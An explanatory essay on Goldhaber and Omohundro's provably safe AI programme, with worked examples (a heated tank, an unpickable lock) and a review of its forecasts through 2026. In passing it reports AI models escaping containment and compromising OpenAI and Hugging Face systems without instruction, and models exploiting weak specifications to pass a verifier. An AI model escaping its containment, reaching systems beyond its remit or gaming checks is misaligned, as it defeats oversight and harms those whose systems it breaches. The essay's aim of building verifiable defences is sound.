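# "Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects": using Goldhaber and Omohundro's post to enter the field

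## What the post argues and whether its assumptions have held

Provably safe AI is a proposal to let a powerful AI system run, or act on the world, only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements people have set. The proposal uses formal verification, in which a computer checks each step of a proof that a system meets a written specification. Chip designers and the makers of some critical programs have relied on this method since about 2000. It has stayed rare elsewhere because the proofs take so much skilled labour, and the proposal rests on the expectation that AI will do that labour.

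In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro, two advocates of provably safe AI, published *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. They argue that society should prepare to rebuild its software, hardware and institutions on proofs, and they list fourteen projects that would help. Their case relies on forecasts, and the dates for several have now passed, so a newcomer can check how accurate those were before turning to the rest of the argument.

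### Where the post comes from

The starting point is *Provably safe systems*, a September 2023 paper by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research. The paper extends proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, to physical devices. In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a formal proof about what it will do, and a computer won't run any program whose proof fails. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that a DNA synthesiser, a drone or a graphics processor contain secure hardware that checks for compliance with formal rules before the device acts, which they call a provable contract. In their bioterrorism scenario, the attackers would face such a check at every stage, from the AI that designs the virus to the drones that spread it.

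A proof can be trusted even if a possibly hostile AI wrote it, because checking a proof is mechanical, although the search for one can be astronomically long. A proof checker is a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for the formal language MetaMath that takes 300 lines of Python. They propose that AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker, and that humans keep control of the specification, the precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do.

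They call this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in their subtitle. The argument for "only" relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from them. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some course of events violates it, and a capable enough adversary may find that course. The logic holds for a fully described finite machine, but it leaves open whether the proof is short enough for anyone to find and whether the axioms describe the physical machine.

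In May 2024, a larger group of seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). Omohundro was one of the core authors, and Ben Goldhaber coordinated the project with Nora Ammann. The paper gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that combine a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a formal description of a system's surroundings used to bound the effects of its actions. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal belongs to this family, but the 2024 paper's requirements are looser. A verifier may supply an upper bound on the probability of harm where an outright proof is out of reach, and the group allows that there may be other ways to get such guarantees. Goldhaber and Omohundro discussed the prospects in July 2024, and the August post summarises that conversation.

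### An invented example: heating a tank

The following case is made up and small enough to check by hand. The specification is that a tank of liquid must stay at or below 50 degrees. In the world model, one heating step adds at most 2 degrees, the sensor errs by at most 1 degree, and the tank never warms while the heater is off. An AI runs the heater, and nobody understands how it reaches its decisions.

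Between the AI and the heater sits a gatekeeper, a trusted component that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Each step goes as follows:

1. The AI takes the sensor reading and asks to heat, attaching a proof that heating now cannot bring the tank above 50 degrees.
2. The proof checker goes through the proof line by line, admitting as premises only the reading and the world model.
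3. If every line is valid, the gatekeeper turns the heater on for one step. Otherwise the heater stays off.

If the sensor reads r, the true temperature is at most r + 1, because the sensor may read 1 degree too low. After a heating step, the temperature is at most r + 3. This upper bound stays within 50 exactly when r is 47 or less. At higher readings no valid proof exists, so the heater stays off.

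Safety at every step follows by induction. Suppose the tank starts at or below 50 degrees. If the heater stays off, the tank does not warm, so it remains at or below 50. If the heater comes on, the reading was at most 47, so the true temperature was at most 48, and heating leaves it at 50 or less. Either way, the next step begins within the limit, and the same reasoning applies for as long as the tank runs. The argument does not depend on how the AI thinks, so it holds even if the AI is brilliant, broken or hostile.

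The gatekeeper sometimes blocks heating that would do no harm, as when the reading is 48 but the tank is really at 47. This happens because it uses a sound over-approximation, a model that may be imprecise but whose bounds always contain what really happens. Blocking the heater is safe here only because a cool tank hurts nobody. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can simply disable the controller of a moving car, so a system like that needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

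Now suppose the heater actually adds 4 degrees, perhaps because someone fitted a stronger element. At a reading of 47, the tank may be at 48. The checker accepts the proof, the heater comes on, and the tank reaches 52. The proof is still valid, but its premise about the heater was false.

A programmer who types 74 where the rule should have 47 makes a different kind of error. It belongs to the gap between specification and implementation, which covers the ways a system can fail to do what its specification says. A correct proof closes this gap, because nobody can produce a valid proof that the mistyped rule meets the specification. The stronger heater belongs to the gap between world and specification, which covers the ways a system can be proven to meet its specification and still cause harm because the specification or the world model is wrong. A liquid that turns dangerous at 45 degrees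 would belong there too.

Proof does not close that second gap, but one can quantify it. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Say the tank's steps last a minute and ε is one in a million. Over a year, or 525,600 steps, the guarantee should then hold with probability at least about 59%. The central dispute about the programme is whether anyone can write good enough models and specifications for surroundings messier than a tank.

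### The argument

Goldhaber and Omohundro begin with timing. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in June 2024 that human-level AI was likely by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. But they think even a chance of more than, say, 10% that transformative AI will exist by 2030 is enough to require immediate preparation. Transformative AI here means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

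Today's infrastructure could not withstand attackers who have such AI. Accidents and attacks already bring down power grids, phone service and internet services, and Goldhaber and Omohundro write that current security barely holds off human attackers.

Goldhaber and Omohundro think a pause in building dangerous AI would be unstable, since China or another country could gain an advantage while the United States waited. They are no more hopeful about limits on open models, because anyone can put a model's weights on BitTorrent. When they wrote, Meta had just released a Llama model that performed about as well as the best closed ones.

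The remaining option is better defences, which they expect AI to make possible. AI systems were becoming proficient at proving theorems and at generating code with proofs. If AI could also do autoformalization, which means translating ordinary text, mathematics or code into a formal language, the owner of a flawed program could submit it and receive a replacement proven correct. They reported that many researchers in the area believed AI would prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years. They expected hardware to be a much larger project, and wanted the same approach applied to money, contracts and voting.

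The last step in the argument is political. Societies tend to respond to a threat after it has done harm, and then demand prevention in a hurry. An AI-powered attack that took down a power grid or the financial system would create huge demand for secure infrastructure, so it would help to have plans ready. Goldhaber and Omohundro cited the prediction market Manifold for the odds of such an event. Traders there gave a 29% chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026.

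They also sketched an optimistic scenario in which, in 2025, groups fine-tune Llama 4, the expected next version of Meta's model, to generate verified software and hardware. The model spreads, organisations give it their code and documentation, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. Chipmakers do the same for chips. Governments sign treaties enforced by hardware, and graphics processors come to run only AI models that operate under proven constraints.

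### The assumptions in December 2026

We haven't reached 2030 yet, but the post assumed only a 10% chance by then, and little since 2024 has made that look too high. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain.

The worry about infrastructure has held up well, though Goldhaber and Omohundro had terrorists and hostile groups in mind, and in one later case the intruders were AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test of its own models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had instructed them to target. OpenAI later rebuilt its containment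 and set its strongest models to attack it. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, those models escaped hardened virtual machines and discovered new paths to the internet. An ordinary utility can hardly expect to secure its systems better than a company that designs containment for AI.

The post's view of pauses has held up less well, because some have now happened. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model reached external systems, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic then delayed the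 pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay; StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced his explanation in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

So companies can stop for some weeks and start again. But Goldhaber and Omohundro's claim was about a national pause by a country with rivals abroad, and nobody has tried one. Amodei still calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is close to Goldhaber and Omohundro's reason. He wants legislation to slow frontier development instead. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research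 and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The United States would then negotiate an international slowdown and resume only if the talks failed.

One commenter on the original post had already made a simpler version of this point, arguing that even an unstable pause is worth having if it buys time, and that even if only the United States stopped, fewer people would be working on AI that might kill everyone. Omohundro addressed this in an exchange with another commenter. He had signed the open letter calling for a pause and would welcome one, but he thought the letter had slowed nothing, and that extra time has long-term value only if humanity uses it, preferably to work out the pieces of provable safety. This concedes most of the objection, and it means the plan does not depend on pauses failing, since a pause would give it more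 time. The two companies did use their weeks in 2026, but the purposes they name are containment, security and alignment, not formal proof.

The forecast about proofs held up best. Two years from August 2024 was August 2026. That September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems in mathematics, fully formulated in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics and programs (Computational Complexity, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day in its blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These results go beyond "PhD level". The 2023 claim that checking takes little compute also held up. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland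 (2026) ran an independently written checker over the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes.

The certifiers had to confirm that the code compiles, that the proof is valid, that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, and that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The last two checks went quickly because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Anyone hoping to move from mathematics to power grids has no comparable vetted statement of "this power grid is secure". AI has made it much easier to match an implementation to its specification, but people can still prove the wrong statement as easily as before.

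Proof checkers have had bugs too. Lean relies on a small trusted core, the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found a short spike of them in the kernel and in rival checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of producing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Even so, the community now has 36 checkers whose results can be compared, and he wrote one, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme depends entirely on the checker, and the figure of 300 lines of Python understates what it takes to make one trustworthy.

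The warning-shot forecast is harder to score, mainly because the market was a poor measure of what Goldhaber and Omohundro wanted, which was the odds of a disaster that would make the public demand secure infrastructure. *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* resolves Yes only if a single event makes several major AI organisations, including at least two from a list of six, turn sharply and simultaneously towards alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. A blackout that didn't change the labs' priorities would therefore count as No, while an alarming laboratory demonstration could count as Yes even if no utility bought anything in response.

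The events of 2026 suggest that the market should resolve to No under its rules. Separate events that each prompt only one organisation to act do not count, and OpenAI's pauses followed trouble with its own models. Anthropic is not on the list, and its delay came after the deadline and was not prompted by an incident. This is an inference from the criteria, and the market's creator kept the right to decide ambiguous cases.

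The Llama 4 scenario wrongly predicted that proofs would rapidly eliminate the world's vulnerabilities. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, and strong provers arrived through other companies' models. But in October 2026 OpenAI still listed insecure software among the cybersecurity problems that have persisted for decades. It also urged governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses during what may be a brief advantage over attackers. This is ordinary repair done faster, and it competes with the post's plan for the same money and attention.

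A commenter had predicted this kind of trouble, writing that even with powerful AI assistance the programme would take at least "a 5-10-year Manhattan project", too long for Aschenbrenner's timeline. Omohundro replied that AIs would do most of the work, provided people had decided what they wanted. The commenter accepted that but said the bottleneck would be changing what programmers do and upgrading existing infrastructure, especially physical infrastructure. On the first point, Omohundro reasonably answered that programmers need not learn formal verification, only see that it matters and have an AI do it.

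His answer on physical infrastructure was weaker. He called the human response the great unknown, noted how fast Microsoft, Meta and Google were building data centres, and suspected that the big shifts would come only after AI-caused disasters. Data centres show that heavy construction can go quickly when the builder expects to profit. But the owner of a working water plant that nobody has attacked yet has no such reason to replace its controllers, however cheap the proofs become.

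## Choosing among the fourteen projects

If proofs become easy to produce but owners are slow to replace old equipment, a newcomer has to decide which preparations are worth making now. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest fourteen projects in *Provably Safe AI*, numbered but not ranked. The table groups them by the kind of work they require.

| Project | What a finished result would be |
|---|---|
| 1. Better methods for writing specifications | A database of specification parts, searchable by meaning |
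| 9. Composable specifications library | Safety specifications that teams can combine and reuse, with some assurance that nothing is missing |
| 2. Translation between formal languages | Theorems proved in Lean that a programmer can use in Dafny, a language that checks code against its specification |
| 3. Library for probabilistic programming and machine learning | Formal descriptions of the popular methods, with proven bounds on their behaviour |
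| 4. Specifications for physical systems | Each branch of engineering in formal terms, grounded in physics |
| 7. Model of mechanical engineering | The elements of mechanical designs in a form that supports proof |
| 5. Models of security and cryptography | Proofs that existing designs are secure, or new designs that are |
| 6. Provable safety in one domain | A proof that an attacker with stated abilities cannot force a system into a stated unsafe condition |
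| 8. Unpickable mechanical lock | A lock with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically |
| 12. Digital twins | Accurate simulations of software and physical systems |
| 13. Demonstration networks | A small camera or communication network, provably secure from hardware to software |
| 11. Provable hardware | Tamper-evident sensors, secure memory and computing units with proven security |
| 10. Development process | A working method for choosing world models and specifications and keeping them current |
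| 14. Coordination and governance | Shared standards for verification, and ways to enforce treaties through hardware |

### The rule of choice

Goldhaber and Omohundro advise people to prepare for powerful future AI tools rather than put large efforts into building systems with today's tools. They imagine a team that spends a year designing, building and testing software through which an AI safely controls an industrial process. They wrote that in two years, a tool might generate a verified version from a specification in an afternoon. The team's code would then have little value, but a good specification would still be just as useful.

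ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has since acted on much the same reasoning. It had planned to pay a team to develop machine learning for its Safeguarded AI programme, but in late 2025 it cancelled the competition to choose one, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive by default. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded him, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for the machine learning work went to tools for modelling and verification.

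His expectation looks right a year later. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a description of how the processor's instructions behave. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure for the proof, over three million lines. On either count, the trusted part is less than 1% of the proof's length.

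Large verification projects used to take experts years (Tan 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). The DeepMind project took four weeks, according to a report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier 2026).

So by this rule, a newcomer should now leave most proofs to machines and work on the statements to be proved. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and the assumptions around them. Miranda (2026) makes the same case for mathematics in *Asking the Right Question*, and considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

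The rule applies to some specification work too. At DeepMind an AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, so writing them by hand may soon be as poor a use of time as proving by hand. Judging whether a specification has left something out becomes a more valuable skill.

### Specifications and libraries (projects 1 and 9)

These projects suit someone who can read a formal language critically, knows a field where safety matters and likes looking for loopholes. A specification has failed if a program can satisfy it without doing what people wanted. For example, if a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list is easily proved to satisfy it.

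Research on AI-written code shows how common this is. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI could write code and prove that it met a given specification 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He calls this vericoding. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 12,504 specifications and removed the defective ones before testing. It also scored about 4,000 Lean tasks separately because their specifications were weak.

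For most tasks, nine models each had five attempts and received the checker's error messages between attempts. A task counted as solved if any of the nine solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust and 17.9% in Lean. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, so the results are weak evidence about whole systems. The models are also more than a year old now.

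Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of the successes. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. So in about a quarter of the successes, the AI had correctly solved a task other than the intended one.

Stronger AI doesn't fix a weak specification, and training can teach a model to exploit one. Tan, whose thesis Tegmark supervised, rewarded open models when a verifier accepted their Dafny programs. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found they were exploiting holes in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers over several turns. On the remaining tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

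A good first exercise is therefore to take published specifications and try to satisfy each one with a useless program. Project 9 calls for adversarial processes of this kind, and two shared libraries of cryptographic specifications, ArkLib and CompPoly, are already available for practice. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) draws on both libraries and uses AI to write the proofs. The Beneficial AI Foundation is building VeriLib, a toolkit that shows which functions in a program have specifications and which proofs still contain gaps. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) asks volunteers to help write the missing specifications and complete the proofs.

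### Translation between formal languages (project 2)

A translator needs to know two formal languages well, including how they differ. Dafny's integers, for example, have no maximum size, while those in a running Rust program can overflow. Bursuc and colleagues found that AI translators often mishandled such differences. The project has failed if a translated statement passes the checker but no longer means the same thing as the original.

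Most of the progress since 2024 has been in connecting programming languages to provers, whereas Goldhaber and Omohundro also wanted the provers connected to one another. Klaus and colleagues, for example, use tools that translate Rust programs into Lean, where they can draw on Lean's mathematics. In April 2026 Tegmark still described the data from different tools as siloed and incompatible. His foundation had built a common format to link Rust code with proofs in Lean.

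### The dispute over machine learning (project 3)

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, responded to the post by offering to bet up to $10,000 against several of its projects. He predicted, for example, that project 3 would not produce nontrivial bounds, because graphics processors do not always give the same result twice and number formats vary.

Omohundro doesn't bet, but he thought neither obstacle was serious. A proof can use a sound over-approximation of the hardware. In the tank example, a reading of 47 stood for any temperature from 46 to 48. The proof then only has to show that every possible output is outside the unsafe region.

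Interval arithmetic carries such ranges through a calculation. The rule for subtraction is [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], which allows for the worst combination of the two inputs. Omohundro illustrated the weakness of this method with f(x) = x − x, where x is in [0, 1]. The rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. The bound is correct but far too wide, because the rule lets the two copies of x take different values.

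Splitting the range of x into ten pieces of width 0.1 narrows the bound to [−0.1, 0.1] on each piece. But a function with 100 inputs, each split into ten, has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of pieces to check.

In a neural network the excess can compound from layer to layer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. If every input has the same uncertainty, the uncertainty of the sum is that amount times the total size of the weights. If that total is 3 at every unit and nothing between the layers narrows the interval, the interval triples at each layer, and after 50 layers an uncertainty of one millionth grows to about 7 × 10¹⁷. Many of these errors would cancel in the actual network, but the rule calculates the interval as if none did. An interval that wide includes both safe and unsafe outputs, so it can't show that the network is safe.

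Another commenter expected this for the largest Llama model of the time, and had seen intervals grow very wide even for tiny models on toy tasks. Methods that track how values depend on one another do better, but tracking every dependence takes exponential time. The commenter also doubted that a good bound exists, because an attacker who controlled the order in which the hardware adds numbers might be able to steer the AI into dangerous behaviour. In that case, a bound that ruled out such behaviour would be false and couldn't be proved.

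Omohundro replied that advanced AI provers could find much tighter bounds than simple intervals do. He also conceded that trying to bound large networks may not be fruitful, but said his approach doesn't require it. Instead, the large AI would write a program or a simple controller, along with a proof that it is safe. He said an AI that can't do this "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The commenter thought that applying this to every potentially dangerous use would be cripplingly uncompetitive.

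Omohundro in effect gave up on applying project 3 to the networks that worry people most. The project could still produce useful bounds for simple controllers and ordinary statistical methods, though this is a smaller goal. It needs people who know both numerical analysis and machine learning, and it has failed if the bounds are too wide to exclude anything unsafe. ARIA funds some related theory, including a University of Kent project on analysing probabilistic programs. Ammann also sees promise in using neural certificates to prove things about systems with neural controllers. These certificates are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check.

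### Models of engineering and security (projects 4, 5 and 7)

This work needs someone who knows formal methods, together with an engineer or a cryptographer. A model fails if an attacker can exploit something it omits. Omohundro gave the example of steel beams. Engineers have reliable formulas for how beams stretch and bend, but someone who tampers with their manufacture could make beams that fail in ways the formulas don't cover. Rowhammer is a real weakness of this kind in computer memory, in which certain patterns of access to one row of a chip flip bits in neighboring rows. A proof about the chip's digital logic would not rule this out, because the cause is in the underlying physics.

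Project 5 has advanced furthest. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO (the non-profit behind Lean) announced Signal Shot, a public effort to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code (de Moura 2026, in *Lean*). They planned to model the protocol and its attackers, verify individual functions, and then connect the model to the verified functions. In November, DeepMind's agents connected the protocol to the code for one-to-one chats, working on unmodified machine code.

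Chaudhuri and colleagues proved forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone steals today's keys, and post-compromise security, which makes a conversation private again after a break-in. They found no new flaws in the parts they examined. According to the report Schneier quotes, when they tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is good evidence that the specifications were strong enough to catch real mistakes.

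The proofs cover a small test program built around the library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They don't cover group chats, the servers or key generation, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026), so they don't show that Signal as a whole is secure.

Other teams are verifying the cryptographic building blocks. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports proofs for deployed code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, and minor flaws found during the work. The verified code includes ML-KEM, a key-exchange method that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Such a proof establishes that the code follows the method, but the method is secure only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular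 grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Someone working on project 5 therefore has to track which assumptions a proof uses, because a new attack could undermine one after the code ships.

### Demonstrations (projects 6, 8, 12 and 13)

A demonstration needs people to build a complete system and other people to attack it. The builders must first define the adversary class, which is the set of abilities they assume an attacker has. Omohundro told a commenter that any formal security claim is relative to such a class. If an attacker succeeds using only those abilities, the demonstration has failed outright. If the attacker uses other abilities, the proof is still valid, but the builders chose too narrow a class.

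HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, is an encouraging precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

ARIA is now paying for more demonstrations, mainly in software. Of its programme's £59 million, £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had planned a second round of funding for physical applications such as energy and transport, but dropped it because AI was advancing faster than expected and the need in cybersecurity seemed more urgent.

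In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the open-internet connections that power grids and water systems now rely on. This is close to project 13, and it partly solves the problem of the water plant whose owner won't replace its controllers, because a firewall can go in front of the old ones.

The closest work to project 12 is an earlier ARIA grant to HASH, a start-up that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Interviews are only a start, because a digital twin has failed if the real system does something that its model excludes. Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds made a bet with each other about project 8, the lock.

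### Hardware (project 11)

Project 11 would supply the parts for Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts. As Omohundro describes them, these devices erase their cryptographic keys when they sense any physical tampering, so an intruder who opens one can't extract what it holds. He also hopes they could solve social dilemmas. Two rivals might each accept a limit if the other did, and hardware that both trusted could hold them both to it.

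The work needs chip designers, physicists and people who break into chips for a living. It fails if someone can reach the secrets without triggering the sensors. Rowhammer illustrates the risk, because the attacker runs a program and never opens the case.

The visible work is mostly at the design stage. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the US research institute RAND, proposes facilities that would use one-way data links and formally verified protocols to protect trained AI models from the most advanced state attackers. This protection would come with heavy restrictions, including limited connectivity and fixed software. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

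### Process and coordination (projects 10 and 14)

Someone with a background in policy, standards or the social sciences could contribute more here than to the technical projects. A development process has to be usable by people other than its inventors, and regulators and companies have to act on the proofs that a standard covers. Ammann points out the practical difficulty of giving whoever receives a proof good reason to believe that it is about the system actually in use.

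Governance has fallen behind the technology. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, but Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely and has turned to making society more resilient. In August 2026, participants in a US workshop on formal methods for national security and critical infrastructure were still being asked whom they trust and who their adversaries are (Idaho National Laboratory, *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions*, 2026).

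### The neglected projects

Project 7 has no visible successor. Project 4 has only a distant one, Ammann's effort to create a common mathematical language for modelling physical and digital systems. Engineers would still have to write the models. Work inside companies could easily go unnoticed, but Goldhaber had a similar impression. He wrote in a later comment on the post that he had expected at least one relevant project joining physical and digital security to start within six months, and none had.

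An engineer working on one of these would have little competition, and by the rule for choosing projects, the work should keep its value because AI provers will need models of the physical world. Funding would be difficult to get, though. ARIA reviews applications to its open call in quarterly batches and helps applicants find collaborators, but it currently focuses on cybersecurity. Projects 5 and 9 are safer for someone who needs funding or colleagues soon.

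## Worked example: the lock that provably cannot be picked

Project 8 is probably the smallest of the physical projects. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest simulating locks and the ways people pick them, verifying human designs, and having AI create designs that provably resist mechanical picking. Nobody appears to have published such a design, so what follows is a plan for the project. An engineer proving something about a valve or a drone would go through much the same steps.

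### Defining "picking"

In an ordinary pin tumbler lock, the key lifts a row of pins, each to its own height. When every pin is at the right height, the cylinder can turn. A picker lifts the pins to those heights one at a time with a thin tool.

An obvious specification is that the lock opens only when every pin is at the right height, but this doesn't rule out picking. An ordinary lock meets it even when picked, because the picker puts every pin at the right height.

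While turning the cylinder gently, a picker can feel when a pin reaches the right height. This information lets the picker solve each pin separately. A lock with six pins and ten possible heights for each has 10⁶, or a million, possible keys, but solving the pins one at a time takes at most 6 × 10 = 60 trials.

A better specification limits what an attacker can learn. One way to write it uses two conditions:

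- Any single attempt would open the lock for at most one of the possible keys.
- A failed attempt looks, sounds and feels the same whichever key is correct.

If both hold, the attacker learns from a failed attempt only that the key just tried is wrong, so k attempts can test at most k keys. If the locksmith chose one of N possible keys at random, the chance of opening the lock within k attempts is at most k/N.

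Commenters on the post raised cases that a definition would have to settle. One asked about a custom device that does no damage but works mechanically in a way that would surprise anyone thinking of traditional lock-picking, and assumed it would count unless it was a robot arm taking the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that finding a solid definition is a large part of the work, so an arbiter should judge later whether the builders had chosen an adequate one. That is sensible for a bet, but the builders still need a definition before they can prove anything.

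### Choosing the adversary class

The builders also have to say what the attacker can bring and do. They should at least assume the attacker has a bump key, which Omohundro mentioned as a threat to many front doors. The attacker files down all the cuts on a key, inserts it and taps it with a mallet, which takes no skill. A bump key violates the condition about single attempts because the same one works on many locks that take different keys.

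A commenter asked whether an electronically controlled key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. Omohundro said it would be great to have designs that provably resist one. An attacker would learn nothing from the sensors if the lock met the specification above. The adjustable cuts are a harder problem, because they can match any key, including the right one, and will eventually open the lock. At ten seconds per attempt, the device could try a thousand keys in under three hours and a million in about 116 days. A proof therefore has to include a limit on the number of attempts, and the lock needs either very many possible keys or some way to slow the attacker down.

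An attacker can learn the shape of a key without touching the lock. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "locks"*, quotes the inventors of SpiKey, an attack that uses a smartphone's microphone to record the clicks as the owner inserts a key. The time between clicks reveals the depths of the cuts. A lock could satisfy both conditions above and still be vulnerable, because they cover what an attacker learns from failed attempts and SpiKey uses a recording of a successful one. Builders concerned with mechanical picking could reasonably leave microphones out of the adversary class, as long as they say so.

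For the most secure infrastructure, Omohundro would prove security against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. A lock can't meet that standard, because such an agent could cut through the door. A workable proof might instead cover attackers who know the full design, can insert any object that fits the keyhole, can push with up to a stated force, and are not allowed to damage anything.

### Modelling the mechanism

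Omohundro proposes separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it. Today's locks do both in the same place, which pickers exploit. In his preferred design, an attacker can't get any information about the correct key from the part they can reach. This should also make the proof easier, because the builders would mainly have to show that nothing travels back across the barrier between the two parts, without analysing every picking technique separately.

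The main danger at this step is a model that is too idealized. Picking one pin at a time works because the pin holes are never perfectly aligned. When someone turns the cylinder, one pin jams before the others, and the picker can feel which. In a model with perfectly aligned holes, all the pins would jam at once, and someone could use it to "prove" that a cheap front-door lock resists this technique. A model that ignored momentum would not account for bump keys, which work by making the pins jump.

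So the model has to be a sound over-approximation that covers every size and alignment of the parts the factory might produce. If the allowed range is wide enough to include a pickable lock, the proof will fail, and the builders can learn from that failure how precisely the factory has to work. But the model could still leave out a physical effect that matters. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that anyone relying on a world model still has to convince him that it matches the real world closely enough.

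### Proving the property

This step takes much less work than it did in 2024. Omohundro argued that if a programmer already has a correct argument for why a program is safe, having an AI formalise it should take only a small factor more work. He estimated that formal proofs are about four to ten times as long as informal ones. The same may hold for a lock if its designer starts with a good argument.

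Most mistakes at this step are in what people ask the prover to prove. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, which had said that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Still, someone could easily make the same kind of error with a lock. If they enter the wrong dimension for a pin, the result is a valid proof about a different lock.

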